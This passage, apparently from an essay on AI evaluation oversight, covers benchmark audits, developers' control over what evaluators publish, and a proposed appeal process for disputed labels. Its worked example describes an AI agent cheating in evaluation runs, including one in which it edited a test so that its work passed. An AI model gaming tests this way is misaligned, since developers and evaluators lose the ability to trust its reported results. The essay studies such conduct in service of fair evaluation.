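Outsiders had already complained about the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted the day after OpenAI's recommendation, describes an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. The audit found many tests that barely checked the required feature, and one that a model could pass only by giving a wrong answer. A random sample is a better basis for judging a whole benchmark than a set of hard problems, but the post relies on analyses written by Anthropic's Claude. A commenter on the post had audited every task and judged 15% to 24% of them unsolvable, then reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and got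 no reply.

OpenAI had a stake in its audit, since it reports its own models' scores on such benchmarks and benefits if the tests they failed turn out to be unfair. But it also concluded that rising scores on SWE-bench Verified no longer showed real improvement, which did not serve that interest. The outside auditors had less to gain, but they could not make anyone respond to them.

### Who controls publication

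A developer can also dispute an evaluator's finding before the public sees it. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". The following month, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), relying on two unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

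Their main concern was that evaluators working inside a company might take trade secrets to a rival. The parties were discussing whether company employees should watch the evaluators work, and whether to bar evaluators from working at two companies at once. A person with knowledge of past dealings also told Reuters that crucial trade secrets can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

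The companies' concern is reasonable, but a company that decides for itself what counts as a secret can also remove the passage that justifies an unwelcome label. Readers would then see the accusation without its support, or not see it at all.

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, whose time horizon varied greatly depending on how cheating was treated, under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the report. Both sides understood informally that the review was to protect confidential information, not to approve conclusions about risk. METR says it changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result. It was free to publish the parts of the evaluation that depended only on information that is now public.

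OpenAI would nevertheless have had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR's statement is good evidence that OpenAI's review did not change this report. It is weaker evidence about later reports, because an informal understanding may not survive a serious disagreement. An evaluator might also soften a conclusion if it expects an argument.

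### An appeal over the test-editing run

A fairer procedure would give the decision to someone else. Suppose an outside evaluator plans to report that an agent cheated in 14 of 100 runs. Nobody disputes six of these. The developer wants to appeal the other eight, including the test-editing run, which count as cheating only because the evaluator judges what was permitted by what it had intended.

The evaluator first tells the developer which labels it assigned, the rubric version, and the passages each label is based on. The developer then gets access to the full transcripts and files. Outsiders who appeal after publication should get the same material, or have a vetted specialist examine it for them if it is hazardous or secret.

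The developer must state its grounds. It can't plausibly dispute the facts, because the files show the edit and the specification shows that the test was right. It could take reviewer B's side and argue that the rubric is wrong. It could also argue that the evaluator used vague instructions far more often than customers do, but it would need data on real requests to support this.

The dispute then goes to an adjudicator who must not have labelled the run or chosen the rule, which excludes reviewers A and B and the head of evaluations. If the question is whether a reviewer misapplied the rubric, the adjudicator can read the disputed run among others that nobody has appealed, without knowing which is which. Reading the run blind won't settle a dispute about the rubric itself, so in this case the adjudicator considers written arguments from both sides.

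The procedure also needs deadlines. The developer might have ten working days to appeal, and the adjudicator another ten to decide. There would be only one round, as at TREC. The adjudicator gives the decision in writing, with the evidence and reasons, or states that they could not reach one.

Finally, if the adjudicator rejects the rule about permission, the evaluator relabels every run that the rule affected and corrects the published result. If none of the eight runs counts as cheating under the new rule, the rate falls from 14% to 6%. If the adjudicator keeps the rule, the report still gives the 6% figure alongside the 14%. In either case, the report keeps the original result visible, with the date and reason for any change.

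An appeal can also make the result worse for the developer. For example, an adjudicator might notice that nobody regraded the severity of the test-editing run after the decision about permission, and send it back for regrading. This risk discourages frivolous appeals but may deter some honest ones. The adjudicator should also check a random sample of runs that nobody appealed, including some labelled benign.

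### Delay and pressure

Appeals take time, and evaluators often have little before a release. If a developer appealed 60 of 1,000 labels, about the same share as at TREC, and each appeal took half an hour, one adjudicator would need 30 hours. According to NPR, SecureBio had four business days for its entire evaluation of OpenAI's Astra. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to the AEF-1 standard. Other evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

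A developer could delay an evaluation's results until after the release by appealing many labels. The evaluator can prevent that by publishing on schedule and marking the disputed labels as under appeal. However, some of the labels will be wrong, and a later correction may get less attention than the first report. The evaluator can reduce the harm by first hearing the appeals that might change a release decision. If a disputed label has already led the developer to pause a training run, the pause should stay in place until the ruling. An unnecessary pause of a few days is usually easier to correct than a dangerous run that continued during the appeal.

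Pressure from developers is harder to deal with than delay. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators. METR has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with developers, because it works with their unreleased models and uses their products without paying for all the computing power. An evaluator in this position might accept a developer's weak appeal so that it can test the next model.

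An adjudicator from another organisation would help if neither side could dismiss them. The contract could limit the developer's pre-publication review to confidential information and let the adjudicator settle disagreements over redactions. The evaluator could also publish how many appeals it received, who made them and how many succeeded. If the developer won 40 appeals and nobody else filed one, readers would know that every correction had favoured the developer.

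A developer that dislikes these terms can still refuse them and hire a more accommodating evaluator. Kokotajlo therefore wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Such a law could include a right of appeal and a duty to publish the outcome.
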